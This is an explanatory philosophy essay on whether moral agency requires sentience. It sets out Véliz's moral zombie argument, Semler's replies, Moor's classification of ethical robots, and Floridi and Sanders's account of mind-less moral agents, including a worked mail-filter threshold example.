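# Does moral agency require sentience? The moral zombie argument and the case for mindless morality

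## Moral agents, moral patients and feeling: the terms of the question

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, rather than one that merely makes good or bad things happen. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes them moral agents, with followers of Kant stressing reason and followers of Hume stressing emotion. Since the early 2000s, the prospect of machines that make decisions about people has intensified the disagreement over whether a being that feels nothing could be a moral agent. Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that it could not. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders held in 2004 that moral agency needs no mind of any kind.

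In a hypothetical case, a doctor on a hospital ward mistakenly types an order for ten times the dose of morphine she intended. The care robot preparing the evening medicines withholds the dose and alerts a nurse. When the nurse asks why, the robot answers that so much morphine could stop the patient's breathing, that he never agreed to such a risk, and that he would gain nothing from it that could justify the risk. The robot feels nothing, neither worry beforehand nor relief afterwards. It was certainly useful, but did it also act morally, as a nurse would have if she had stopped the same dose and given the same reasons?

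### Agents and patients

Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, distinguishes moral agents from moral recipients. A moral agent has duties, is accountable for at least some of its conduct, and is open to praise and blame. A moral recipient, now usually called a moral patient, is a being that others must consider for its own sake.

An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Someone who hurts an infant wrongs it, but an infant that tips hot tea over its mother wrongs nobody. A hurricane is neither, because it cannot wrong the people it kills and nobody can wrong it.

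Neither an infant nor a hurricane is a moral agent, but for different reasons. Any agent must be able to act, and Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, explains action by the mental states behind it. A man acts when he drinks milk because he fears dehydration and believes the milk will quench his thirst, but he only behaves when he blinks because sand has blown into his eye. A hurricane can only behave, so it is not an agent. A small child can soon act, for example by reaching for a cup because it wants the cup. According to Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, toddlers are agents but not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

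The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reports that philosophers normally take all moral agents to be moral patients. On the Kantian view, persons are the only agents and the only patients, and cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians extend moral consideration to every being with feelings, so many animals are patients, though not agents. Neither view obviously allows for an agent that cannot be wronged. Haksar doubts that there could be one, except in a "weak sense" of agency that includes robots and corporations.

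The care robot would be an awkward exception to the claim that every moral agent is also a moral patient, since a thing that cannot suffer may have no good of its own to harm. That doesn't show that the robot isn't an agent, as Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), explains. If sentience is necessary and sufficient for being a patient, and also necessary for being an agent, then every agent is a patient. But whether agents must be sentient is the question in dispute, so an argument that they must be cannot assume that every agent is a patient.

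### What "moral agent" may mean

In its loosest use, "moral agent" means a source of good or bad effects. The robot qualifies because it probably saved a life, but a patch of ice can qualify too. In an example from Semler's thesis, a pedestrian slips on ice and hurts her back. The ice caused the injury, but nobody could expect it to meet a moral standard, and it did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* draws the same line between causal and moral responsibility, noting that young children can cause outcomes for which they are not morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders exclude the ice by requiring that the thing be an agent of a certain kind. In this minimal sense, a moral agent is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil, whatever goes on inside it.

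Most philosophers require more of a moral agent. They may mean a being that has duties, or one that acts for moral reasons, or one that people can fairly blame. Brey combines these in what he calls the standard conception. On this conception, a moral agent reasons, judges and acts with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to meet moral standards, and is responsible for what it does. Brey treats responsibility as following from the other features, and concludes that only rational adult humans qualify.

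Definitions of moral agency do not always make clear which features are essential to it. Haksar's definition, as Semler quotes it, starts from duty: moral agents are "those expected to meet the demands of morality". Haksar then adds accountability, praise and blame, but does not say whether a moral agent needs all of them. The philosopher Gary Watson starts from competence. He describes moral agents as able to "act effectively and competently in moral matters", and adds that they govern themselves and answer to others for what they do. Semler points out that Watson leaves open whether self-government and answering to others are part of moral agency or only needed to become competent. This matters for the care robot. It is competent, at least with morphine, but it is hard to see how it could answer to others beyond producing an explanation on request.

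Duty and blame also seem to separate in some cases. Haksar (1998), in *Collectives and moral agency*, observes that adults tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may punish the child if that does some good, without thinking that the child deserves to suffer. One could reply that the "ought" is only a teaching device. Semler answers, in a thesis, that people call a child's punch wrong even among themselves, when the child is not there to learn from it. This answer is persuasive for a ten-year-old but much less so for a two-year-old.

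A better case is Lennie, the farmhand with a mental impairment in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, an example Semler takes from the philosopher Michael McKenna. Lennie kills animals and finally a woman without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. He seems to have done wrong without being to blame. Semler calls such a being a deontic moral agent, whose acts can be right or wrong, to distinguish it from a responsible moral agent, who can also deserve blame.

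Semler adds the case of a man who steals a colleague's dog under threat, and who also does wrong without being to blame. This case proves less than Lennie's because the thief is an accountable adult who is excused only for this act. A critic could say that only beings who are accountable in general can do wrong. Semler replies that this would make the simple capacity to do wrong depend on the more sophisticated capacity to be accountable, even when the latter plays no part. The reply has some force, though the critic need not accept that doing wrong is the simpler capacity.

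Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Véliz and Semler would both grant that a machine without feelings can do a great deal of good and harm, but they disagree about whether it could be a moral agent in this strict sense.

### Conscious, sentient, or neither

"Consciousness", like "agent", is ambiguous. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as the pain of burning one's hand. Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, means that the information a mind registers is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action, whether or not the mind feels anything. The care robot registers the order, checks it against the patient's records, acts on the result and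 reports it afterwards. It therefore has access consciousness or something very close to it, but by stipulation it has no experience. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency, so the argument is about whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary too.

Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Seeing a square is an experience, but it is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A creature that had only neutral experiences like this would be conscious but not sentient. Véliz finds such a creature conceivable and therefore frames the argument in terms of sentience, on the view that pleasure, pain and emotion are the experiences that matter most for moral agency. Véliz leaves open whether sentience and phenomenal consciousness are ultimately the same thing.

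The sentience requirement holds that only sentient beings can be moral agents in the strict sense, and the consciousness requirement holds that only phenomenally conscious beings can. Anything sentient is conscious, so the sentience requirement entails the consciousness requirement. A possible moral agent with no experience would refute both. The creature of shapes and tones is conscious but not sentient, so if it could be a moral agent, that would refute only the sentience requirement.

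Some philosophers think moral agency requires consciousness for reasons that have little to do with pain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998) traces one of these reasons to the experience of moral effort. Kantians admire the person who resists temptation for the sake of the moral law, and they hold that such effort makes sense only from the point of view of the person making it. A computer may solve a hard mathematical problem ingeniously, but there is nothing heroic in that. The argument is about experience in general, though it may still imply a need for sentience, since it is hard to imagine a temptation that has no felt pull.

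The philosophical zombie is the usual device for separating what a being does from what it feels. A zombie is an imagined physical and functional duplicate of a human being that has no experience. If it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. Robert Kirk used the idea in 1974 against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Chalmers with its most systematic use, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). *Describing zombies* lists the steps of Chalmers's argument: our world contains conscious experiences, and a world physically identical to ours but without them is logically possible. Chalmers concludes that facts about consciousness are something over and above the physical facts, and that materialism is false. Kind, in *Chalmers’ Zombie Argument*, explains that zombies probably could not exist under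 our laws of nature, but that the argument requires only that they could have existed. Critics focus most on the move from what people can conceive to what is possible, which Chalmers describes in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*.

The care robot is not a zombie in this sense, because it is made of different material from a nurse and does only some of what a nurse does. It is easier to discuss, because someone who thinks zombies are impossible, or has no opinion about physicalism, can still ask whether the robot acted morally. Véliz applies the zombie idea to ethics with the moral zombie, a being that behaves just as a human moral agent does but feels nothing.

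### Being a moral agent and acting as one

"Moral agency requires consciousness" could mean that only conscious beings can be moral agents. It could also mean that consciousness has to play a part in each act for which someone deserves praise or blame. The second claim is much easier to attack. People drive without being aware of every press of the brake. An experienced nurse might catch the morphine error out of habit while thinking about something else, and few would deny that she caught it herself and deserves credit.

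Such examples do not show that a being with no experience could be a moral agent. The nurse is conscious, and a defender of the consciousness requirement can say that her habits grew out of years of conscious attention to people in pain. A nurse also remains a moral agent while she is asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes having the powers that make someone a responsible agent from being responsible for a particular exercise of them.

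Semler notes that philosophers who play down consciousness, such as Nomy Arpaly and George Sher, have mostly been concerned with particular acts. The dispute over the care robot is about the capacity for moral agency. Semler imagines a team of computer scientists and philosophers who can give a robot any sophisticated ability except consciousness, and who want to know whether it could be a moral agent.

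### Moor's ladder

Both sides describe machines with a classification from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are those whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Qatar's robot camel jockeys also count, because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, as when a cash machine pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm warns that the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means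 that their thoughts are about something. Moor's main example is normal adult humans.

If the care robot merely had a ceiling on morphine doses, it would belong in the same category as the cockpit alarm. Its answer to the nurse suggests that it is an explicit ethical agent, provided that the considerations it listed really produced the decision. One way to test this would be to change the case. If a dying man in great pain knowingly asked for a dangerous dose, an explicit ethical agent would at least have to weigh the matter again, whereas a ceiling would block the dose as before.

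Moor thinks that explicit ethical agents could act from ethics, and not just in accordance with it, while lacking consciousness. A chess computer plays well without being conscious because it has the information it needs and processes it properly, and Moor asks why ethics should be different. One answer is that people often care whether someone did the right thing for the right reason, whereas a good chess move is good whatever led to it. Moor does not claim that such a robot could be blamed. If it went wrong, it would be causally responsible, and the remedy would be to repair it. His explicit agent thus has one part of moral agency in the strict sense, acting for moral reasons, but not the other, being open to blame. Véliz denies that anything without feeling could act even for moral reasons. On that view, explicit and full ethical agents are a single category, because nothing that lacks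 sentience could recognize an ethical problem and respond to it adequately. The robot's explanation to the nurse, however apt, does not give a reason that the robot itself had.

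## The moral zombie argument, premise by premise

To show that the care robot had no reason of its own to withhold the morphine, Véliz has to connect acting for a reason with feeling. She does so through two features that philosophers usually build into moral agency: autonomy, which is roughly governing oneself, and moral responsibility, which is answering to others for what one does. In steps, the argument runs:

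1. A moral agent must be autonomous, morally responsible, or both.
2. To be autonomous or responsible in the senses that matter to morality, a being must grasp moral reasons and value what is at stake in them.
3. To grasp what it means to harm someone, a being must have felt pain or pleasure itself.
4. To value anything, a being must be able to feel.
5. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
6. Therefore, moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

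The premise about harm covers fewer cases than the premise about valuing. In one of Véliz's examples, someone asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it moved for the reason she gave. But pain would be mostly irrelevant if she had asked the zombie to return a book as it had promised, and Véliz says only that the zombie's response to reasons is questionable "at least in some moral cases". The premise about valuing applies to every case, because a being that cannot value anything cannot care about a promise or a sore foot. The general conclusion therefore rests mainly on that premise.

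Zombies feel nothing by definition, but the claim that algorithms feel nothing is a factual one, and Véliz admits that she cannot prove it. She cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either, but she sees too little evidence of feeling in both cases and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. She suspects that a sentient machine would need a body like ours, since a racing heart and goose bumps are part of how people feel. If engineers did build one, her argument would not exclude it from moral agency. *Artificial Persons* (2026) sets the factual question aside by discussing only systems stipulated to have no experience.

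A moral zombie gives to charity, defends the vulnerable and betrays its friends, all without pleasure or guilt. Véliz finds such a creature conceivable, but this shows only that something can do good and harm without feeling, as a hurricane can do harm. She finds it incoherent to call the creature a moral agent, just as it would be incoherent to call a wax apple a fruit, even if it fooled everybody. Chalmers argues that something is possible because people can conceive of it, whereas Véliz argues that sentience is necessary for moral agency because people cannot coherently conceive of a moral agent without it. Some philosophers, however, find an unfeeling moral agent conceivable, so the charge of incoherence depends on the premises that support it.

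The argument makes sentience necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. A mouse, for example, feels pain but is not a moral agent. Véliz says the same of psychopaths, or at least that they are not full moral agents. She suggests that a moral agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which only a sentient being can have. In a footnote, she says she takes every moral agent to be a moral patient too, but none of the six steps relies on this, so the argument is not circular.

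### Eight senses of autonomy

Engineers call a vacuum cleaner autonomous if it can clean a room unaided, but this is plainly not the kind of autonomy that matters to morality. To find the kind that does, Véliz goes through eight senses of autonomy that Nomy Arpaly has identified in the literature.

| Sense of autonomy | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personal efficacy | Getting about in the world without help | Drop: a tornado needs no help either |
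| Independence of mind | Thinking without relying on others | Drop: a chess computer does this and is clearly no moral agent |
| Right to self-determination | Being entitled to run one's own life | Drop: the right protects moral agents, so it presupposes moral agency |
| Authenticity | Acting on one's true convictions | Drop: a person who distrusts her convictions and imitates others is still a moral agent |
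| Self-identification | Having a coherent self-image and owning one's desires | Drop: a calm person who once screams at a partner is still a moral agent |
| Heroism | Living up to an ideal, such as the Stoic's calm | Drop: most competent adults would fail |
| Self-governance | Deciding how to act, by values one can reflect on and endorse | Keep |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Recognizing reasons as reasons and acting on them | Keep |

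The tornado and the chess computer are weaker counterexamples than the others. They show that a thing can have some kind of independence without being a moral agent. But a mouse is sentient without being a moral agent, and Véliz rightly doesn't count that against the sentience requirement. She later gives a better reason, that people can be morally responsible without much independence of mind or body. Slaves can also be responsible, even though others violate their right to run their own lives.

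The two remaining senses are closely related, because nobody can govern herself in the way morality requires without understanding reasons. Véliz thinks responsibility is a better guide than autonomy, because there are two practical reasons for wanting to know who is a moral agent and only one applies to zombies. Doctors need to know whether a patient can decide for herself, partly to protect her from choices she would regret, and a zombie doesn't need that protection. People also need to know whom to hold to account when things go wrong, and this reason does apply to zombies, because they can cause harm. Following Arpaly, Véliz holds that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she did it for the reasons that make it right. A nurse who stopped the overdose merely to embarrass the doctor would deserve none. The dispute is therefore about what it takes to act for a moral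 reason, whether one starts from autonomy or from responsibility.

### The nurse and her zombie twin

The cleanest way to test whether moral agency requires feeling is to compare two beings that differ only in whether they feel. A nurse and her full philosophical zombie twin are such a pair, because they share every functional state. For each state that the doctor's order produces in the nurse, and that leads her to pick up the telephone, her twin has a state with the same causes and effects. The care robot is a worse comparison because it differs from a nurse in many other ways. Behaving like a nurse is not enough either. Véliz describes moral zombies by how they act, but a machine might act exactly like a person by looking up every response in an unimaginably large table. Someone could deny that this machine is a moral agent simply because it never reasons, an objection that does not apply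 to the full zombie, which has the same functional states as a person who reasons.

Suppose the nurse stops the tenfold dose. On an identical ward, her zombie twin also stops it and gives the same explanation. If the patient had been a dying man who knowingly asked for a dangerous dose, both would have hesitated equally long. Years later, both tell the story to students, and their voices shake at the same word. Since the two behave identically, feeling cannot explain any difference in their conduct.

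The zombie's behavior is a problem for part of Véliz's case. She calls sentience the foundation of an "internal moral lab", in which people imagine what an act would do, flinch at the memory of pain and hold back. This is a plausible account of how feeling guides human beings, but the zombie also flinches and holds back, guided equally well by whatever takes the place of remembered pain. Véliz also imagines a woman with a religious upbringing whose feeling of dissatisfaction leads her to change the course of her life. If the woman stops going to church, her zombie twin stops too.

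So if feeling matters to moral agency in this comparison, it must matter as part of what moral agency is, not through its effects on what agents do. This kind of claim can be reasonable. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a real one, but it is still a forgery because the central bank did not issue it. It is easy to explain why a banknote's origin matters, because money would soon be worthless if anyone could print it. Véliz needs a similar explanation of why feeling matters, and she intends her premises about harm and valuing to supply it.

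Either side can easily beg the question here, because words like "understand" and "value" can describe what a state does or how it feels. If valuing a patient's life means protecting it, ranking it above convenience and risking it only for weighty reasons, then the zombie values it, and the premise that valuing requires feeling is false. If valuing includes certain feelings by definition, the premise is true but trivial, and the claim that a moral agent must value things in that sense still needs defending. Saying that the zombie doesn't *really* care only restates the conclusion, unless one can say what is missing and why morality requires it.

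Semler runs the opposite risk. She imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why and offers compensation, and she sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. But Véliz need only grant that the zombie knows it did wrong in the sense that it can say so and act accordingly. Semler also argues that a zombie will use moral concepts just as people do, but this shows that it has those concepts only if having a concept consists in being able to use it. In her thesis, Semler requires that people could in principle test for every criterion of moral agency, and grants that this method fails if moral agency has a necessary feature that nobody can observe. Her method would therefore fail if feeling were necessary, since every test would give the same result for a person and her zombie twin.

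Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is more explicit about what the zombie argument leaves open. Lu would credit an AI system with an ethics of its own if it could derive moral principles, form intentions based on them and revise them on reflection. A zombie could do all this, so Lu concludes that these capacities do not presuppose experience. The conclusion is correct, but it follows from Lu's functional definition of the capacities. Lu accepts that observation alone cannot settle whether experience is part of being a complete moral agent, and that an opponent may still hold that it is.

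### What algorithms cannot do

Many of Véliz's remarks about algorithms do not concern feeling. She says people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it. In the United States, algorithms find customers for expensive, low-quality for-profit colleges by looking for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements, or whose searches suggest they are worried about post-traumatic stress. These algorithms do not wonder whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people, and they cannot quit for more ethical work. A self-driving car cannot one day decide it wants to enjoy the countryside, and a killer robot cannot think over the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist.

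A full zombie would have none of these limitations. A zombie recruiter for one of the colleges could have doubts about the job, or at least voice them, talk them over with a friend and resign. A zombie soldier could become a pacifist and go to prison for it. Véliz acknowledges that moral zombies, unlike algorithms, might appear to govern themselves and respond to reasons. Her case against zombies rests on their lack of feeling: nothing moves them, so their goals are not their own. The remarks about persuading and quitting would count against an algorithm even if it could feel pain. They are good evidence that the algorithms she describes are not moral agents, but they do little to support the sentience requirement.

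Véliz could answer that algorithms have these limitations because they lack feeling. She says that the trouble with algorithms is that they have no sentience to help them change their programming, not that someone programmed them, since genes and culture program people too. Her view that only a sentient being could deal adequately with ethical problems is partly a prediction about what engineers can achieve, so a machine could prove it wrong. Véliz remarks that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least shut itself off in protest. If an unfeeling program did so and could defend its decision under questioning, that would be evidence against the prediction, but not against the claim that moral zombies are incoherent as moral agents, which does not depend on what unfeeling things can do.

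### The functional equivalence objection

A functionalist about morality holds that being a moral agent is nothing more than acting like one. As Véliz states the objection, an algorithm is a moral agent if it seems to respond appropriately to moral reasons, makes decisions that minimize harm and changes its behavior when people criticize or punish it. The objector points to the debate about machine intelligence. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese Room to argue that a computer could mimic understanding by following rules, without understanding anything. Interest in the argument has since tapered off, and people now talk comfortably about intelligence without experience. The objector asks why we shouldn't accept moral agency without experience too.

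Lu draws a similar comparison with board games. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to brute-force search and evaluation rules written by people. AlphaGo and its successors learned Go partly by playing against themselves, and found moves that professionals began to study and adopt. Many people said these programs had real insight into the game. Lu thinks people would have similar grounds for crediting a machine with its own ethics if it responded to new moral cases in new ways, on principles nobody had supplied, and people could learn from it.

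Véliz replies that engineers may never build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent, because morality is not codifiable. No set of rules would let anyone who followed it act well, however poor their moral competence. Morality is more like a skill than a body of facts. A program that follows instructions can only use proxies for what matters. For example, a programmer who wanted it to avoid causing suffering might instruct it not to make people frown or cry. It would behave tolerably until it had to vaccinate a child, who might cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but eventually a case would come up that no exception covered.

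This argument does not answer the functionalist, who claims that a functional equivalent would be a moral agent, not that anyone can build one. It also has little to do with feeling, as Semler argues against other philosophers who appeal to codifiability. On Semler's view, any problem with rules lies in how people program machines, and an agent without consciousness need not follow a moral rulebook. The nurse's zombie twin, for example, vaccinates the child and comforts it afterwards without relying on a rulebook any more than the nurse does.

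The worry about proxies is stronger than the worry about rules. Developers now train many systems on human ratings, and Lu objects that a machine that improves this way may only be getting better at earning reward points, which are also a proxy. But being able to feel does not guarantee that an agent will avoid following a proxy, since a nurse can also mistake a quiet patient for a comfortable one.

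Véliz gives more weight to another reply, that crediting algorithms with moral agency would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. That is a reason to be careful about how we describe algorithms, but it does not bear directly on whether a zombie could be a moral agent. She might reject this distinction, because she treats who counts as a moral agent as a practical question and avoids metaphysics. But a purely practical argument could show only that calling zombies moral agents is unwise, not that it is incoherent.

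Véliz's best reply is that people want different things from morality and from intelligence. Someone using a machine to count how often a word appears in Shakespeare does not care whether the machine is in awe of his language, but someone who has been wronged does care whether the wrongdoer meant it. This is a good answer to a functionalist who looks only at behavior. It is less effective against one who also looks at what produces the behavior, because a spiteful man's zombie twin has a state that does everything his spite does. Véliz must say that this state is not ill will unless its owner can feel, and she does say that zombies cannot act from good or ill will because they are not sentient. But in the passage she quotes, Arpaly treats good will as responsiveness to moral reasons and does not mention feeling. The passage therefore supports Véliz only if responding to moral reasons requires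 feeling, which is the point in dispute.

### Semler's strategy and the burden of proof

Semler agrees with Véliz that existing AI systems are not moral agents, but denies that their lack of consciousness is the reason. Demanding accounts of moral agency require intentional action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that each of these capacities could exist without phenomenal consciousness. Intentional action, for example, requires beliefs, but a woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so take her passport to Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything. If the same holds for every capacity, a being with no experience could have them all. In her published article, Semler allows that this may shift the burden of proof without settling the matter. Defenders of the consciousness requirement must then explain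 why an unconscious being does not properly meet the criteria, or name another capacity that moral agency needs and that requires consciousness.

The woman with the passport is conscious, however, as are nearly all the people in Semler's examples. In her thesis, Semler asks readers to collect the beliefs, desires and intentions that involve no feeling and to imagine a being that has only those. It is not obvious that they can, because a conscious person may have any one of these states without feeling, yet a being that never feels anything may be unable to have them at all. Semler concedes that her claim about moral understanding is partly speculative, since no existing being understands morality without consciousness. She also concedes that she will not convince people whose theories of responsibility center on emotion.

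The side that bears the burden of proof has offered arguments. Véliz tries to explain with her premise about harm why an unfeeling being falls short of moral agency, and in her premise about valuing she names a capacity that she thinks requires feeling. We still need to find out whether such premises are true.

### The premises still to be tested

Both sides can grant that zombies feel nothing. The others are open to dispute:

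- **A moral agent must be autonomous or responsible.** Floridi and Sanders ask only for a much thinner autonomy, the ability to change state without direct prompting from outside, and they do not require moral responsibility. They therefore count some mindless systems as moral agents in the minimal sense.
- **Autonomy and responsibility require a being to grasp and value moral reasons.** This is plausible, but a functionalist can accept it and say that a zombie grasps and values them too.
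- **Grasping harm requires having felt pain or pleasure.** A being that had never felt anything, and still understood why the overdose would have wronged the patient, would be a counterexample.
- **Valuing requires feeling.** If an unfeeling being could want the patient to live for his own sake, and not merely carry out an instruction to keep him alive, this premise would be false.

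## Morality without a mind: Floridi and Sanders

Semler accepts Véliz's demanding idea of moral agency and argues that a being without feelings could meet it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, make the idea less demanding. They separate being a moral agent from being responsible, and conclude that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they call "mind-less morality". They do not argue that machines think or feel, and they count it as an advantage that people can discuss the good and harm machines do without settling that question first. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restates the argument at length and defends it against objections.

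### Levels of abstraction

Floridi thinks people disagree about what an agent is partly because they describe things in different ways without saying so. He imagines overhearing three people at a party discussing an object they don't name. A collector says it has had only one owner, a tinkerer says its engine is not the original, and an economist says its spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though a motorcycle or an airplane would also fit. Their statements are compatible because each person is interested in different features.

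Floridi calls such a feature an observable. More exactly, an observable is a variable with a stated type and a statement of what it represents, such as a number that stands for a patient's temperature. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and an interface is a collection of levels. (In the 2004 paper, "interface" means the observables at a single level.) To analyze a system, one picks a level and records the values of its observables. The values at a given moment are the system's state. When a value changes, the system makes a transition to a new state, either in response to something outside it or by itself.

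A level for the care robot might contain the dose ordered, the dose given and the alerts sent. A more detailed level would add the contents of the robot's memory. A change that seems spontaneous at one level may turn out to be a response to some input when viewed at another.

Floridi holds that some levels of abstraction serve a given purpose better than others. Someone who asks for a telephone number will accept it with or without the country code, but not a string of letters. Whether something is an agent always depends on the level, so whoever chooses the level should give a reason for the choice.

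### Three conditions for being an agent

At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that affects its surroundings. Floridi notes that an earthquake would then be as much an agent as a person, so he adds three conditions.

A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. A postbox is interactive, but a pendulum is not. A system is autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it, as a pendulum does when it swings. A postbox is not autonomous. A system is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience, as a person does. A juggernaut, a massive processional wagon that crushes whatever is in its path, is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable.

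Floridi classifies these and other systems as they would appear in about thirty seconds of video:

| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Juggernaut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the entries are debatable. Half a minute of video would hardly show whether a thermostat had changed its rules. Elsewhere, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that reads the temperature and the patients' data and controls the heater, and he says it is not adaptable.

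Menace, Donald Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine, shows how much depends on the level of abstraction. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, filled with colored beads that stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the matching box. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win, and after enough games Menace never loses.

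Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and pick its own moves, but cannot see it learn. At that level, it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it is not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also look into the boxes and read the instructions sees that the rule never changes, only the stock of beads it is applied to. At that level, Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

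Most users of commercial software are in the position of the tournament spectator, because they cannot read the code. Floridi considers theirs the appropriate level for such software. Oddly, if the company published the code, the program would stop being an agent for anyone who studied it, although the program itself had not changed. Floridi can reply that things are agents only relative to a level, and that a nurse might not count as an agent either at a level detailed enough to show how each change in her brain followed from the one before. But then agency depends partly on what the observer cannot see, which is an uncomfortable basis for anything of moral importance.

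### From agents to moral agents

Floridi requires only that a moral agent be capable of what he calls morally qualifiable actions, meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil.

Floridi applies this level of abstraction to two carers, H and W. Both monitor a hospital patient, make decisions based on past cases and revise their procedures when treatments fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is a program. Floridi asks whether you could tell which is which, and says that if you can't, you should agree that some programs are moral agents. This follows only if the level of abstraction includes everything moral agency requires, and Véliz would say it leaves out feeling.

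Floridi and Sanders can leave the agent's mind out of their definition of a moral agent because they locate evil in what happens to the victim. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, they define an evil action as one that damages its victim severely and unnecessarily, or could do so. They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system. In the 2013 book, Floridi equates evil with an increase in "metaphysical entropy", roughly the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, including stones and data files. One can reject this account of evil and still use the definition of a moral agent, since killing a hospital patient is bad on almost any view.

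The definition probably counts some unexpected things as moral agents. The immune system responds to infections, changes without outside prompting and alters its responses after exposure to a germ, so at a suitable level of abstraction it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It can also save or kill a person. Yet few people would say that an immune system does wrong when it attacks a transplanted kidney. Floridi could accept the example, because being a moral agent in the minimal sense does not imply being at fault, but the example shows that being a moral agent in this sense implies very little.

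### A mail filter's record

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to judge whether an agent is good or evil. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people set an upper limit on that number, which Floridi calls the tolerance. According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. Floridi thinks it more realistic to tolerate a fixed percentage of mistakes from a mail filter that is still learning.

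Suppose that a clinic installs a filter that learns from the staff's corrections. The threshold function divides the number of messages wrongly deleted by the number received, and the clinic tolerates 2 percent. The filter's first week goes as follows:

| Day | Received | Wrongly deleted | Share that day | Share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Tuesday | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
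| Wednesday | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Thursday | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Friday | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Judged day by day, the filter was bad on Monday and good from Tuesday onward. Over the whole week, it wrongly deleted 17 of 1,000 messages (1.7 percent), so it counts as good. If a single violation makes an agent evil, Monday's figure makes the filter evil, unless the clinic allows it a learning period, as Floridi does for a game-playing program like Menace.

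If the clinic had set the limit at 1 percent, the filter would have been bad over the week as a whole and good only on Thursday and Friday. At 3 percent, it would have been good every day. The company that sells the filter might propose 3 percent, while a patient waiting for a biopsy result would want a limit close to zero. The patient also has reason to object to the function itself, because it counts a lost biopsy result and a lost newsletter as one mistake each. The clinic could give the biopsy result more weight, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

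Floridi acknowledges that people use ethical judgment to set the tolerance. Anyone can then check whether the filter complies, which is useful, but the people who set the tolerance do all the moral thinking. Unlike the filter, a nurse who sorted the mail by hand could object that 2 percent was too lax for a clinic.

### The four objections

Anyone who thinks H and W may differ in a way that matters has to say how. Floridi considers four possible differences: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility.

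The teleological objection is that artificial agents have no goals. Floridi answers that one could easily add goal-directed behavior to the level of abstraction, and that H and W would both still qualify, because programs can show it too. He leaves it out so that the analysis can also cover groups and institutions. This is a good answer if having a goal means steering toward a result, but it does not answer Véliz, who thinks an agent has a goal of its own only if it can care about that goal.

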